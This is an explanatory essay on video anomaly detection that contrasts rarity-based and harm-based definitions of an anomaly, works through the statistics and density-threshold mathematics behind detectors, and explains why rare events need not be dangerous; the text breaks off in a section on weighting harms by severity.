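# Rare or dangerous: two definitions of anomalous behavior in video surveillance

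## What is the difference between an unusual event and a dangerous one?

Video anomaly detection is a branch of computer vision in which software scores each part of a video by how anomalous it is, usually so that a person can review the highest-scoring parts. Researchers have developed it for street and station cameras, hospital wards, roads and self-driving cars. In *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning*, Noghre, Pazho and Tabkhi (2025) give the usual reason for wanting it, which is that no operator can watch thousands of hours of mostly uneventful footage, and software could pick out the crimes and accidents.

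"Anomalous" has two meanings in this work. An event is anomalous under a rarity definition if it is improbable given what the camera normally records, and under a threat definition if it causes harm or is likely to.

### Four kinds of event on one platform

For example, a camera might record platform 2 of a railway station at half past eight on a weekday morning. Several hundred commuters walk from the ticket gates to the platform and wait. A man walks the length of the platform backwards, filming his daughter. A passenger faints and falls onto the track. When the next train's doors open and the crowd presses forward, a thief takes a phone from someone's coat pocket.

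| Event | Frequency | Harm | Anomalous by rarity? | Anomalous by threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters walk to the platform | Common | Harmless | No | No |
| A man walks backwards, filming | Rare | Harmless | Yes | No |
| A passenger falls onto the track | Rare | Harmful | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes a phone in the crowd | Common | Harmful | No | Yes |

The two definitions classify the commuters and the fall the same way but differ on the man walking backwards and the thief. A station manager who installs a rarity detector to find threats will get a false alarm for the man walking backwards and no alarm for the thief.

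The theft counts as a common event because the camera records only one person standing close behind another and an arm moving in a crowd, which happens whenever a full train boards. A rarity definition applies to these measurements, and they are ordinary. Crime figures are a different measure of how common theft is. British Transport Police's *BtP Update* (2025), a bulletin for an area of north-west England that includes Preston, puts theft of passenger property at 14.3% of the 676 crimes recorded there since April 2025, which makes it one of the main offences. Measured against the number of journeys, however, every harm at a station is rare. For the whole British mainline, the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025) counts 10,231 assaults on passengers and the public in the year to March 2025, 43% of them harassment. Passengers made over 1.7 billion journeys that year, or about 166,000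 for each assault.

Writers often switch between the two definitions without saying so. Noghre and colleagues call anomalies rare "by definition" and list crimes, accidents and medical emergencies as the things to detect. *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) moves within two paragraphs from violence, theft and road accidents to a general definition, "anything that deviates from an established pattern or rule". The man walking backwards fits that definition, but his behavior has nothing to do with violence, theft or road accidents.

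### What statisticians mean by an outlier

The rarity definition comes from statistics, where people had to decide what to do with a measurement that did not fit the others. In 1887 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *On Discordant Observations*, defined discordant observations as those that appear to differ from their neighbours "in respect of their law of frequency", meaning the rule that governs how often values of each size occur. His example used totals of ten random digits, which cluster around 45, and supposed that the only possible mistake was to add or subtract 100. In the series 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136, the last number must then be a mistake, while the 23 is a sound total, although the odds against it were about 100 to 1. In a second series, where a mistake could be small enough to pass for a real total, a 73 turned up against odds of about 250 to 1, and Edgeworth left open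 whether it was a mistake. Improbability alone settled neither case. Edgeworth could judge the first series because he knew what mistakes were possible, which he did not know well enough to judge the 73.

Edgeworth also saw that the best rule for discarding observations depends on whether the person calculating wants to be "most frequently right" or "least seriously wrong". He considers the harm a bad decision could do when choosing that rule, but not when defining what makes an observation discordant.

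Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, repeats his 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. In one of his examples, one of ten copper wires broke at 596 pounds. The average was 575.2 pounds and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 8.70, so that wire was 2.39 standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in little more than one sample in a hundred, though a quicker test, Dixon's, narrowly does not flag the value. Grubbs concludes only that someone should investigate the wire. It may be an extreme case of ordinary variation, in which case it stays in the data, or it may reflect an error in the procedure or the recording. Where the experimenter already knows that the procedure went wrong, Grubbs recommends discarding the observation "whether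 or not it agrees with the rest of the data". A bad measurement can look ordinary, as the theft on the platform does.

*Identification of Outliers* (Hawkins, 1980) defines an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". This definition adds a suspected cause to rarity. Anyone with the data can compute the deviation, but the different mechanism is a hypothesis, and the deviation is only evidence for it. On the platform, most people move as they do because they are catching a train. The thief has another purpose but leaves almost the same trace as they do. The man walking backwards is also doing something other than catching a train, and he is harmless. Even an observer who could identify mechanisms perfectly would therefore still have to determine which ones cause harm.

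Computer scientists later included the analyst's interests in the definition. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines anomalies as patterns that "do not conform to a well defined notion of normal behavior", and adds that all anomalies, whether they come from card fraud, terrorism or a breakdown, are "interesting to the analyst". Data that hinder the analysis and do not interest the analyst are noise. For a security guard, interesting presumably means harmful, and frequency alone cannot show whether an event is harmful. The survey also warns that people with malicious aims often adapt until their actions appear normal. On the platform, that would move an event from the rare and harmful group to the common and harmful one.

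Some authors also distinguish an anomaly from an outlier and a novelty. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A new breed is a novelty, and the model has to be extended to cover it. None of the three terms implies danger, but the differences matter to users, who often want to study anomalies and discard outliers as noise. Ruff and colleagues still call all three anomalies because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Each method picks out observations of low probability, and low probability alone is not enough to tell a dog from a LaPerm.

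### Threat, crime, rule-breaking and suspicion

The threat definition is easy to confuse with related ideas such as crime. Much of the harm at stations involves no crime. According to the Office of Rail and Road, slips, trips and falls caused 83% of the 1,254 injuries that sent mainline passengers and members of the public straight to hospital in the year to March 2025. In the same year, 320 people died by suicide or suspected suicide on the mainline and the London Underground. Conversely, a passenger who goes through the gates without a ticket commits an offence but endangers nobody.

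Rule-breaking covers more than crime, and it too only partly overlaps with harm. Noghre and colleagues give a bicycle on a pedestrian-only sidewalk as an example of an anomaly, which breaks a rule but usually hurts no one. Walking onto a railway line also breaks a rule, and 17 people died while trespassing on the British mainline that year, excluding suicides.

Suspicion is an observer's judgement that behavior may be a sign of harm, and it can be wrong. A woman who lets four trains leave without boarding may look suspicious to a guard but be waiting for a friend. In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, British Transport Police explain that officers may arrest someone and later clear them of suspicion, that a court may convict someone who was never arrested, and that crimes, named suspects and arrests do not necessarily correspond one to one. The force recorded 8,944 arrests in England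 and Wales in the year to March 2025. A model trained on those arrests would primarily learn whom officers suspected.

A single question can combine all of these. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) is about vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. One of the paper's test questions is whether a series of frames shows an "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous event", and the model may answer only yes or no. For the man walking backwards, "yes" is correct if the event only has to be anomalous but wrong if it has to be dangerous, and a guard who receives the answer cannot tell which adjective prompted it.

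### How a detector works

Most video detectors turn footage into alerts in the same way:

1. Software reduces each frame, or each short run of frames, to features, which are measured properties such as a person's speed, position or pose. In many systems a neural network works out its own features from the pixels.
2. A model converts the features into a score for the frame. A higher score means more anomalous.
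3. The system compares the score with a threshold that somebody has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system sends an alert to a person, who looks at the clip and decides what to do.

The choice of features limits what a detector can recognize. A detector that reduces people to moving stick figures copes better with changes of light and background, but Noghre and colleagues point out that it may lose details such as a weapon in someone's hand. If the features omit the weapon, it cannot affect the score under either definition. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more true anomalies but also causes more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious a miss and a false alarm would be at that site.

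Two ways of training the model in the second step dominate the research. In normal-only training, which papers often call semi-supervised, developers use video that they assume contains no anomalies. The model learns, for instance, to predict the next frame or to reconstruct the present one from a compressed version. Its error serves as the score because the error tends to be large for movements unlike those in the training video. Ruff and colleagues explain that developers train this way because labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and those that are available seldom represent every kind. Normal-only training fits the rarity definition closely, but it depends heavily on the training video being free of anomalies. If thefts took place on platform 2 during the weeks of recording, the model learns to treat theft as normal.

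Weakly supervised training uses both normal and anomalous videos. A person labels whether each video contains an anomaly, but not when or where it occurs. The usual method, multiple instance learning, treats a video as a bag of short segments and counts the bag as anomalous if at least one segment is. A common training rule pushes the highest segment score in an anomalous video above the highest in a normal one. Over many videos, scores rise for whatever the anomalous videos share and the normal ones lack. The labeller's choice of what counts as an anomaly therefore shapes what the model learns. Labelling fights and robberies as anomalies can train it towards a threat definition, at least for those events.

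### How researchers score a detector

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Calculating the AUC doesn't involve choosing a threshold, but someone must first decide which frames are anomalous.

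Suppose a rarity detector scores one frame of each event on platform 2. It gives 0.9 to the fall, 0.8 to the man walking backwards, and 0.1 to both the theft and the commuters. If the testers label the frames by rarity, the fall and the man walking backwards are the anomalies. Both score higher than the other two frames, so the AUC is 1. If the testers label by threat, the anomalies are the fall and the theft. The fall still scores higher than both normal frames, but the theft scores lower than the man walking backwards and ties with the commuters. Counting the tie as half, the detector ranks 2.5 of the 4 pairs correctly, so the AUC drops to 0.625 even though the scores haven't changed.

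Published AUCs also have the weakness that nearly all the frame comparisons behind them are between different videos, because researchers normally pool the frames of all the test videos first. In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee (2026) found that only 0.071% to 0.388% of the pairs came from within one video on four standard test collections for weakly supervised detectors. They then trained simple classifiers that gave every frame of a video the same score, so they could not identify when something happened. The best of these classifiers still reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the collection.

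The imbalance also affects normal-only detectors. One of them, TrajVAD-P, had a pooled AUC of 0.886 on the ShanghaiTech collection and an AUC of 0.916 for pairs within the same video. The second figure had almost no influence on the first because fewer than 1% of the pairs came from the same video. An operator with one camera on platform 2 needs the score to rise when the passenger falls, but a pooled AUC mostly measures how scores compare across different videos.

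## How is rarity turned into a mathematical definition?

To apply a rarity definition, software needs a description of what normally happens and a rule for how improbable an event must be to count as anomalous. Ruff and colleagues express both in terms of probability. They treat each observation as a point x, which is a list of feature values. The "law of normal behavior", P⁺, is the distribution of these points when nothing anomalous is happening, and p⁺(x) is its probability density. The anomalies are then the set

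A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

which contains every possible observation whose density is at or below a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau).

Density is probability per unit of the feature, not probability itself. Speed varies continuously, so the probability that someone walks at exactly 1.3 m/s is zero. If the density around 1.3 m/s is 0.8, then about 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%, of people walk at speeds within a 0.01 m/s band around that value.

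### Choosing the threshold

The definition is useful only if normal behavior occupies a small part of what is possible. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. It requires a threshold for which the observations with a higher probability density form a region that is not empty but has a small volume (a length if there is one feature, an area if there are two). Normal events can still fall outside this region. The standard bell curve extends forever in both directions, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. On platform 2, most people walk at similar speeds along a few routes from the gates to the platform edge, which are a small part of all possible routes and speeds. Anomalies can lie anywhere else and need not resemble one another.

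Developers can set τ by choosing a level α, the share of normal observations that they are willing to flag. The threshold is then the density at the edge of the smallest region that contains at least 1 − α of the probability. In practice, they estimate the density from training data and set τ so that a share α of the training observations has an estimated density below it. If α is 0.001 and 20,000 passengers use the platform in a day, the detector will flag about 20 normal passengers a day. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a higher α may be worthwhile in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where a miss can have serious consequences, but less so in monitoring, where large amounts of data would produce many false alarms.

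The definition also requires P⁺, the distribution of normal events, which is known in only a few settings, such as those that follow certain laws of physics. Ruff and colleagues add that a user may sometimes specify the concept of normality, "as in juridical laws". For example, a station manager who forbids standing beyond the yellow line specifies what is normal without counting how many people stand there. In most cases, though, developers estimate P⁺ from recordings. If a share η of the recorded events is anomalous, they are estimating the mixture (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻ rather than P⁺ alone, where P⁻ is the distribution of the anomalies.

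### One walk, two measurements

For any α, infinitely many regions contain a share 1 − α of the probability. With a bell curve, a developer could leave out the two tails, or leave out a thin slice in the middle and so label the most ordinary values anomalous. The density rule avoids the second choice by selecting the smallest such region. However, the size of a region depends on what the developer measures.

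Suppose a camera watches people cross a zone 10 metres long. One developer records each person's speed, v, and another records the crossing time, t. Because t = 10/v, the two measurements contain the same information. The probability density of t equals the density of v times v²/10. Suppose the density of v is 0.05 at 0.2 m/s, a very slow walk, and 0.01 at 5 m/s, a run.

| Person | Speed | Density of speed | Crossing time | Density of crossing time |
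|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walker | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 | 50 s | 0.0002 |
| Runner | 5 m/s | 0.01 | 2 s | 0.025 |

Whether the runner or the slow walker is rarer depends on whether we measure speed or crossing time. A threshold of 0.02 on the density of speed flags only the runner, and a threshold of 0.001 on the density of crossing time flags only the slow walker.

The rankings reverse because equal ranges of speed do not cover equal ranges of crossing time. People within a range 0.01 m/s wide around 0.2 m/s have crossing times spread over about 2.5 seconds. Around 5 m/s, a range of the same width covers only 0.004 seconds. The slow walkers are therefore spread thinly along the time scale, while the runners are packed together. Neither developer has made a mistake, and more data would not make their rankings agree.

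### Why a perfect model does not settle the question

Researchers first encountered this difficulty in a puzzling experimental result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN collection, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Other researchers proposed explanations such as errors in the estimated densities or the odd geometry of high-dimensional data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the difficulty can remain even when the density is exactly right.

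Le Lan and Dinh start from a principle of invariance. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn anything, a detector should give an event the same label even if the measurements are re-expressed through a continuous, reversible transformation. Such a transformation loses no information, and they take the label "anomalous" to belong to the event rather than to the numbers that record it. They compare this to classification, where a perfect classifier for photographs could be converted to work on any reversible re-encoding of them and would still give every photograph the same label.

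Density thresholds violate this principle because of the change-of-variables formula. If a function f turns x into f(x), then

new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |J(x)|,

where J(x), the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In the walking example, the stretch is 10/v², which is 250 for the slow walker and 0.4 for the runner. Dividing 0.05 by 250 gives 0.0002, and dividing 0.01 by 0.4 gives 0.025.

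The developer can make every point equally dense by replacing each person's speed with the share of people who walk more slowly. Exactly 1% of people then have a value between 0.50 and 0.51, as do 1% between 0.98 and 0.99. The density is 1 everywhere, so any density threshold flags either everyone or nobody. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to several features by transforming them one at a time, replacing each feature with its rank among observations that have the same values of the earlier features. This method is called the Knothe-Rosenblatt rearrangement.

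Le Lan and Dinh also show how to impose almost any ranking of points by density. A developer chooses a score s(x) for every point, which only has to vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. The developer then stretches a single feature by a local factor of p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the original density. This divides the density by the same factor, so the new density at each point is s(x). If a passenger's fall and a commuter's walk differ in their features, someone could make falls look common and walking look rare by changing one number per observation. Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could manipulate a detector this way without altering the model it had learned.

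Requiring the features to follow a familiar distribution does not help either. Some methods train a network to produce features that follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, whose dense and sparse regions are well known. For data with at least two features, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of any two chosen points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The transformation twists a small region containing both points, like a whirlpool. A plot of all the data would show the same pattern before and after, even though a normal event and an anomalous one had changed places.

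Typicality tests, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed as a remedy, fail for the same reason. They address a real problem with density. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with D features, density is highest at the centre, but when D is large, nearly all observations lie at a distance of about √D from it. A density threshold therefore treats the centre as most normal, although almost no observations fall there. A typicality test flags an observation if the logarithm of its density is far above or far below the average. But after the transformation that makes every point equally dense, every point matches the average, so the test flags nothing. The swapping transformation leaves the average unchanged but swaps the test's results for the two points.

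These proofs assume continuous features and a density above zero everywhere. The second assumption would fail if an event were truly impossible under normal conditions, because its density would be zero and no stretching could raise it. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight random noise in the measurements makes every density positive, and that in practice models spread some probability over the whole space. The formula does not apply to discrete data, such as words, but they point out that the choice of categories can change probabilities in a similar way.

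### How much ordinary choices matter

Few developers would choose a transformation designed to defeat their own detector, so ordinary transformations matter more in practice. Physicists have measured their effect because they search for new particles among unusual collisions. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that linear changes preserve the density ranking because they stretch every part of the scale equally. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour is therefore harmless. Non-linear changes can reverse the ranking, and some are routine. For example, physicists often replace the mass of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, with its logarithm. When Kasieczka and colleagues selected the 1% of simulated collisions with the lowest density, first using the mass and then its logarithm, the two selections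 agreed on only about 20% of events. Taking the logarithm of speed would also reverse the walking example, giving densities of 0.01 for the slow walker and 0.05 for the runner.

Changing the color format has a similar effect on photographs. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated that expressing colors as hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue changed each photograph's log density by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, for 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. In the experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, the average gap between the images of house numbers and those of animals and vehicles was 1.07 bits per dimension. The choice of color format could therefore change whether some photographs are classed as anomalous.

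Even without any transformation, density can differ from what people mean by rare. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black. About one pixel in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a human eye, but they had the same density as the black ones, because they all had almost the same color values while the black pixels were spread over a volume of values a thousand times larger. A density threshold would therefore flag only the dark grey pixels.

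### Can a good representation solve the problem?

A developer could accept this and reply that a detector does not need to work in every representation. People build their knowledge into a detector by choosing what it measures. Someone who knows that, at a particular site, running matters more than dawdling can measure speed and has good reason to ignore the results under other transformations.

The best evidence for this reply comes from features learned by neural networks. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that density is "not inherently flawed" as a score and that the problem is applying it to pixels, where backgrounds, colors and textures dominate. They passed photographs through pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and estimated the density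 of those features. Photographs from the ImageNet collection counted as normal, and images from four other collections as anomalous. The same density method had an average AUC of 0.638 with the encoder MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINO's successor, DINOv2. The choice of encoder affected the results more than the choice among three detection methods.

Ding and colleagues repeated the test on microscope images of tissue, treating those without tumors as normal and those with tumors as anomalous. The AUC was 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. Knowledge built into the representation clearly helps. But DINO had done well on the first test, so a representation that suits one kind of anomaly can be poor for another. We cannot tell which kind it suits from the densities alone.

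Better networks may reduce some of this difficulty. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 pairings of a pretrained network with a task, covering both images and text. They compared two detectors that need no labels. One measures how far an observation's features lie from the overall average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The other examines the shape of the density close to the observation. Both improved as the networks improved, and the gap between them nearly disappeared. The choice of detector may therefore matter less to developers who have a strong pretrained network. But both detectors used the same features, so their agreement does not show that those features suit every purpose.

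Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give reasons to doubt that any single set of features would work for every kind of anomaly. They applied a distance-based detector to features from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated normal images from a given collection of anomalies, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot reliably identify the useful features without examples of the anomalies they want to find.

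A network may also never learn the features that distinguish anomalies from normal cases. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used dogs as the anomalies. The training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the distance-based detector reached an AUC of only 0.537, barely above chance. On platform 2, features learned to tell walking from sitting could be just as unhelpful for telling a pickpocket from the passenger behind.

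The reply about good representations is therefore only partly right. A developer who knows which behavior to look for can choose features that make it improbable. Le Lan and Dinh would agree, since they want developers to state such knowledge openly. But their argument still applies after the irrelevant features are removed. Speed and crossing time are both meaningful descriptions of a walk, yet they give opposite rankings.

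### Scores that do not depend on the representation

Dauncey and colleagues accept the principle of invariance and propose a score that satisfies it. They calculate the gradient of an observation's log density with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how strongly the observation would push the model to change if added to the training data. Re-expressing the data adds a term to the log density, but that term does not depend on the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. The resulting detector outperformed a typicality test in most of their pairings of models and image collections. The choice of model still matters, because they caution that assumptions about which observations are similar often enter through the parameters instead.

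Developers can also compare p⁺(x) with a second density that describes the anomalies. Dividing one density by the other cancels the stretch factor they share. The developer has to guess how anomalies are distributed, but Zhang and Wischik (2022) note in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that using a plain density threshold already amounts to guessing that they are spread evenly. In practice, a ratio can still depend on the representation. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of a method that has this problem because it builds the second density by replacing random pixels with evenly distributed values.

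Developers can also count events in categories. The share of people who run through the 10-metre zone is the same whether a developer measures speed or crossing time, as long as both use the same cut-off for running. Le Lan and Dinh accept probabilities of this kind, but someone has to choose the categories. Whether the man who walks backwards on platform 2 counts as rare depends on that choice. He is ordinary if the category is "people moving along the platform", but almost any commuter could be rare if it is as narrow as "men in blue coats who pass the third bench at 8:31".

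Physicists continue to use low density despite these problems. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of methods for finding unknown particles, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) call the dependence on coordinates an "inherent limitation of all outlier detection methods". They also explain that no statistical test can be sensitive to every possible departure from normal. They still recommend outlier detection when researchers cannot build a suitable comparison sample or must judge events one at a time as they occur, as is often the case with live cameras.

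### Where harm would enter

Zhang and Wischik argue that low density is a reasonable test of whether an observation is an outlier, but not of whether it came from a different source. In their example, normal observations follow a bell curve, and observations from another source follow a much narrower bell curve with the same centre. Because the second group clusters closer to the centre, its average density under the first curve is higher than that of the normal observations. A thief who moves exactly like an average passenger would be in the second group.

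The definition A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ} does not include harm. The density p⁺ describes how observations are distributed under normal conditions, τ reflects how many alarms the operator will tolerate, and x contains whatever the developer chose to measure. At 5 m/s, the runner in the 10-metre zone has the same density whether they are late for a train or chasing someone with a knife. In the tissue test, the detector found something harmful because Ding and colleagues had chosen tumors as the anomalies and kept them out of the training images. A developer can likewise choose features that make dangerous acts improbable, but must first learn from another source which acts are dangerous.

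## When does rarity indicate harm?

Developers who cannot say in advance which acts are dangerous often flag rare acts instead, hoping that these include the dangerous ones. A short derivation shows when this should work.

Let π be the share of all events that are harmful, q(x) the probability density of the harmful events, and p(x) the density of all events, harmful and harmless together. Among a large number N of events, about N × p(x) × dx have features within a small range dx around x. Of those, about N × π × q(x) × dx are harmful. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that an event with features x is harmful:

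P(harm | x) = π q(x) / p(x).

A rarity detector ranks events by 1/p(x) alone. The share π is the same for every event, so only q(x) can make this ranking differ from a ranking by probability of harm. If q(x) is constant, meaning that threats are spread evenly over all possible feature values, an event half as common is twice as likely to be harmful, and the two rankings match. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no other score can achieve a higher AUC in this case.

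### When threats resemble normal behavior

The two rankings also agree when q(x) is not perfectly flat, provided it falls more slowly than p(x) as events become rarer. If q(x) falls faster, they disagree badly, and rarity no longer works as a sign of harm.

Suppose that one event in 1,000 is harmful, and that a camera measures only how far a passenger's path deviates to the left or right of the usual route. For harmless events, this deviation follows a bell curve. The table gives the number of harmful events per million, first among people on the usual route and then among people three standard deviations from it.

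| Distribution of threats | Harmful per million on the usual route | Harmful per million far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, up to 10 standard deviations either side | 125 | 11,200 |
| Bell curve twice as wide as the harmless one | 500 | 14,400 |
| Bell curve half as wide as the harmless one | 2,000 | 0.003 |

In the first two rows, an operator who reviews the rarest paths first also reviews the most dangerous ones first. In the third row, thieves stay in the densest part of the crowd, so the rarity ranking is exactly backwards and the operator would reach the thieves last.

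*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) warns that methods flagging low-density behavior "can perform arbitrarily poorly" when threats are far from evenly spread and overlap with normal behavior.

Their remedy is to compare two recordings. One contains only normal events, with density p₀(x), and the other is an unlabelled mixture that may include novelties. The ratio of the two densities is

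p(x) / p₀(x) = (1 − π) + π q(x) / p₀(x),

which rises and falls with q(x)/p₀(x), whatever shape q has. If close contact made up 3% of events in a month without thefts and 3.3% in a later month, the excess could reveal that thieves were at work, even though close contact is common in both months. One theft would not produce a visible excess, however, and Blanchard and colleagues accept that a single novelty among common events will look normal. The method also assumes that ordinary behavior is the same in both recordings. A new timetable that crowded the platform would raise the figure just as thieves would.

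### The guess inside a rarity detector

A rarity detector depends on an assumption about what anomalies look like, even though its developer trains it only on what usually happens. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed this in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* by proving that finding low-density regions is equivalent to distinguishing real data from artificial data.

The developer labels the recorded observations "real". The developer then chooses a reference distribution, μ (mu), generates artificial observations from it, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Let h(x) be the density of the real observations relative to the artificial ones, so that h(x) = 2 where the real ones are twice as concentrated. If real observations make up a share s of the mixture, the probability that an observation at x is real is

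s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

The best possible classifier labels an observation "real" wherever its probability of being real exceeds one half, which happens where h(x) is greater than (1 − s)/s. A developer who wants to flag everything with a relative density of at most ρ (rho) therefore sets s = 1/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 0.25, the mixture is 80% real and 20% artificial. Where h(x) = 2, an observation has an 89% chance of being real. Where h(x) = 0.1, the chance is 29%, so the classifier labels the observation "artificial" and the detector raises an alarm. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that as an imperfectly trained classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible, the region it labels artificial approaches the low-density region, and the reverse holds too.

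If μ is flat, h(x) is the ordinary density up to a constant factor. Setting a threshold on ordinary density therefore gives the same detector as training a classifier against evenly scattered artificial anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods implicitly assume a flat μ, so the user chooses only ρ. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, describe the reference as "a prior on the distribution for anomalies", an assumption the developer makes before seeing any. Assuming a flat μ also means something different for each choice of features, because evenly spread speeds do not give evenly spread crossing times. The flat assumption remains common in work on images and video, according to *BAAF* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images.

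The detector flags an event x when h(x), the density of events relative to a reference distribution μ, is at most a threshold ρ. The developer has to guess μ and ρ from general knowledge. Suppose that μ is the true distribution of harmful events, with density q, and that ρ = 2π, where π is the fraction of all events that are harmful. If p is the density of all events, then h(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the detector flags x when p(x)/q(x) ≤ 2π. This is equivalent to π q(x)/p(x) ≥ ½, where the left side is the probability that x is harmful, so the detector flags exactly those events that are at least as likely to be harmful as not. Steinwart and colleagues call this a hidden classification problem, because every event is harmful or harmless but nobody has the labels. If the guess is wrong, a detector can be nearly perfect at finding low-density regions and still very poor at separating harmful events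 from harmless ones.

Steinwart and colleagues tested four methods on 16 months of network traffic from one computer. They wrote that they would have preferred a reference distribution that captured anomalous behavior, but they used a flat one because two of the rival methods allowed nothing else. The results therefore measure how well each method found sparse regions of the traffic data, not how well it detected attacks.

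Detectors that assume anomalies are spread evenly can still work well. Davenport and colleagues took five standard datasets, including three on breast cancer, heart disease and thyroid disease, and trained detectors on one class only, treating the other as anomalies. In some cases the detector did nearly as well as a classifier trained on both classes, and they concluded that the assumption is "often quite robust". In those cases the second class presumably lay mostly where the first was sparse. For older methods, estimating the dense region directly seems obviously better than training a classifier against uniform noise. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that this intuition does not seem to carry over to deep networks when the anomalous examples are natural images.

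Flagging rare events can also be defended in theory when nothing is known about the threats. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, by El-Yaniv and Nisenson, treats detection as a game. The detector knows the exact distribution of normal events and may raise false alarms on at most a fixed share of them. An adversary then chooses the distribution of threats. Flagging rare events uses up less of the false-alarm allowance, so the detector can cover more kinds of event. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, among fixed rules, flagging the rarest events gives the best guaranteed result, provided that the adversary has enough freedom. For every possible threat distribution that favours the more common of two events, there must be another that favours the rarer one at least as strongly. If two events are equally common, the reverse of every threat distribution must also be possible.

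The guarantee fails without that freedom, as their small example shows. Three kinds of event make up 6%, 9% and 85% of normal behavior, and the detector may flag at most 10% of it, so it can flag the first kind or the second, but not both. If threats take these forms 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, flagging the second kind catches twice as many threats as flagging the first, even though the second is more common in normal behavior. Pickpockets lack the freedom that the proof requires because they have to stand close to their victims.

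### A million station visits

The invented counts below illustrate the difference between rarity and harm. They cover a million visits to a station, of which the 949,500 not listed are uneventful.

| Event | Count | Harmful cases | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in costume | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fight | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Wheelchair reversing on a ramp | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Unattended bag | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
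| Running | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Close contact in a crowd | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, using shares in place of densities. For fights, π is 189 in a million, q is 28 of the 189 harmful cases, and p is 30 in a million, so π q/p is 28/30.

A detector that flags every type seen fewer than 100 times raises 100 alerts and catches 28 of the 189 harms (15%), all of them fights. Of the 72 false alerts, 50 are for wheelchair users, who move in a way that few other passengers do. The detector misses all 150 thefts because they fall under close contact, the most common type on the list. Raising the threshold enough to include that type would produce 50,500 alerts.

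Rarity and harm are nevertheless linked in these numbers. Only 189 events are harmful, so no type that occurs more than 378 times can be harmful more often than not. If harm is rare overall, an operator who wants alerts that are usually right must look among rare types. But rare types are not necessarily harmful, as the costumes and wheelchairs show. An operator willing to act on weaker evidence, such as the one chance in 200 that close contact is a theft, has no reason to search only rare types.

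### Adding severity

So far every harm has counted equally, but a bomb is worse than a stolen phone. Decision theorists account for this with expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the station manager assigns a severity of 1 to a theft or an offence by someone running, 10 to a fight and 10,000 to a dangerous bag.

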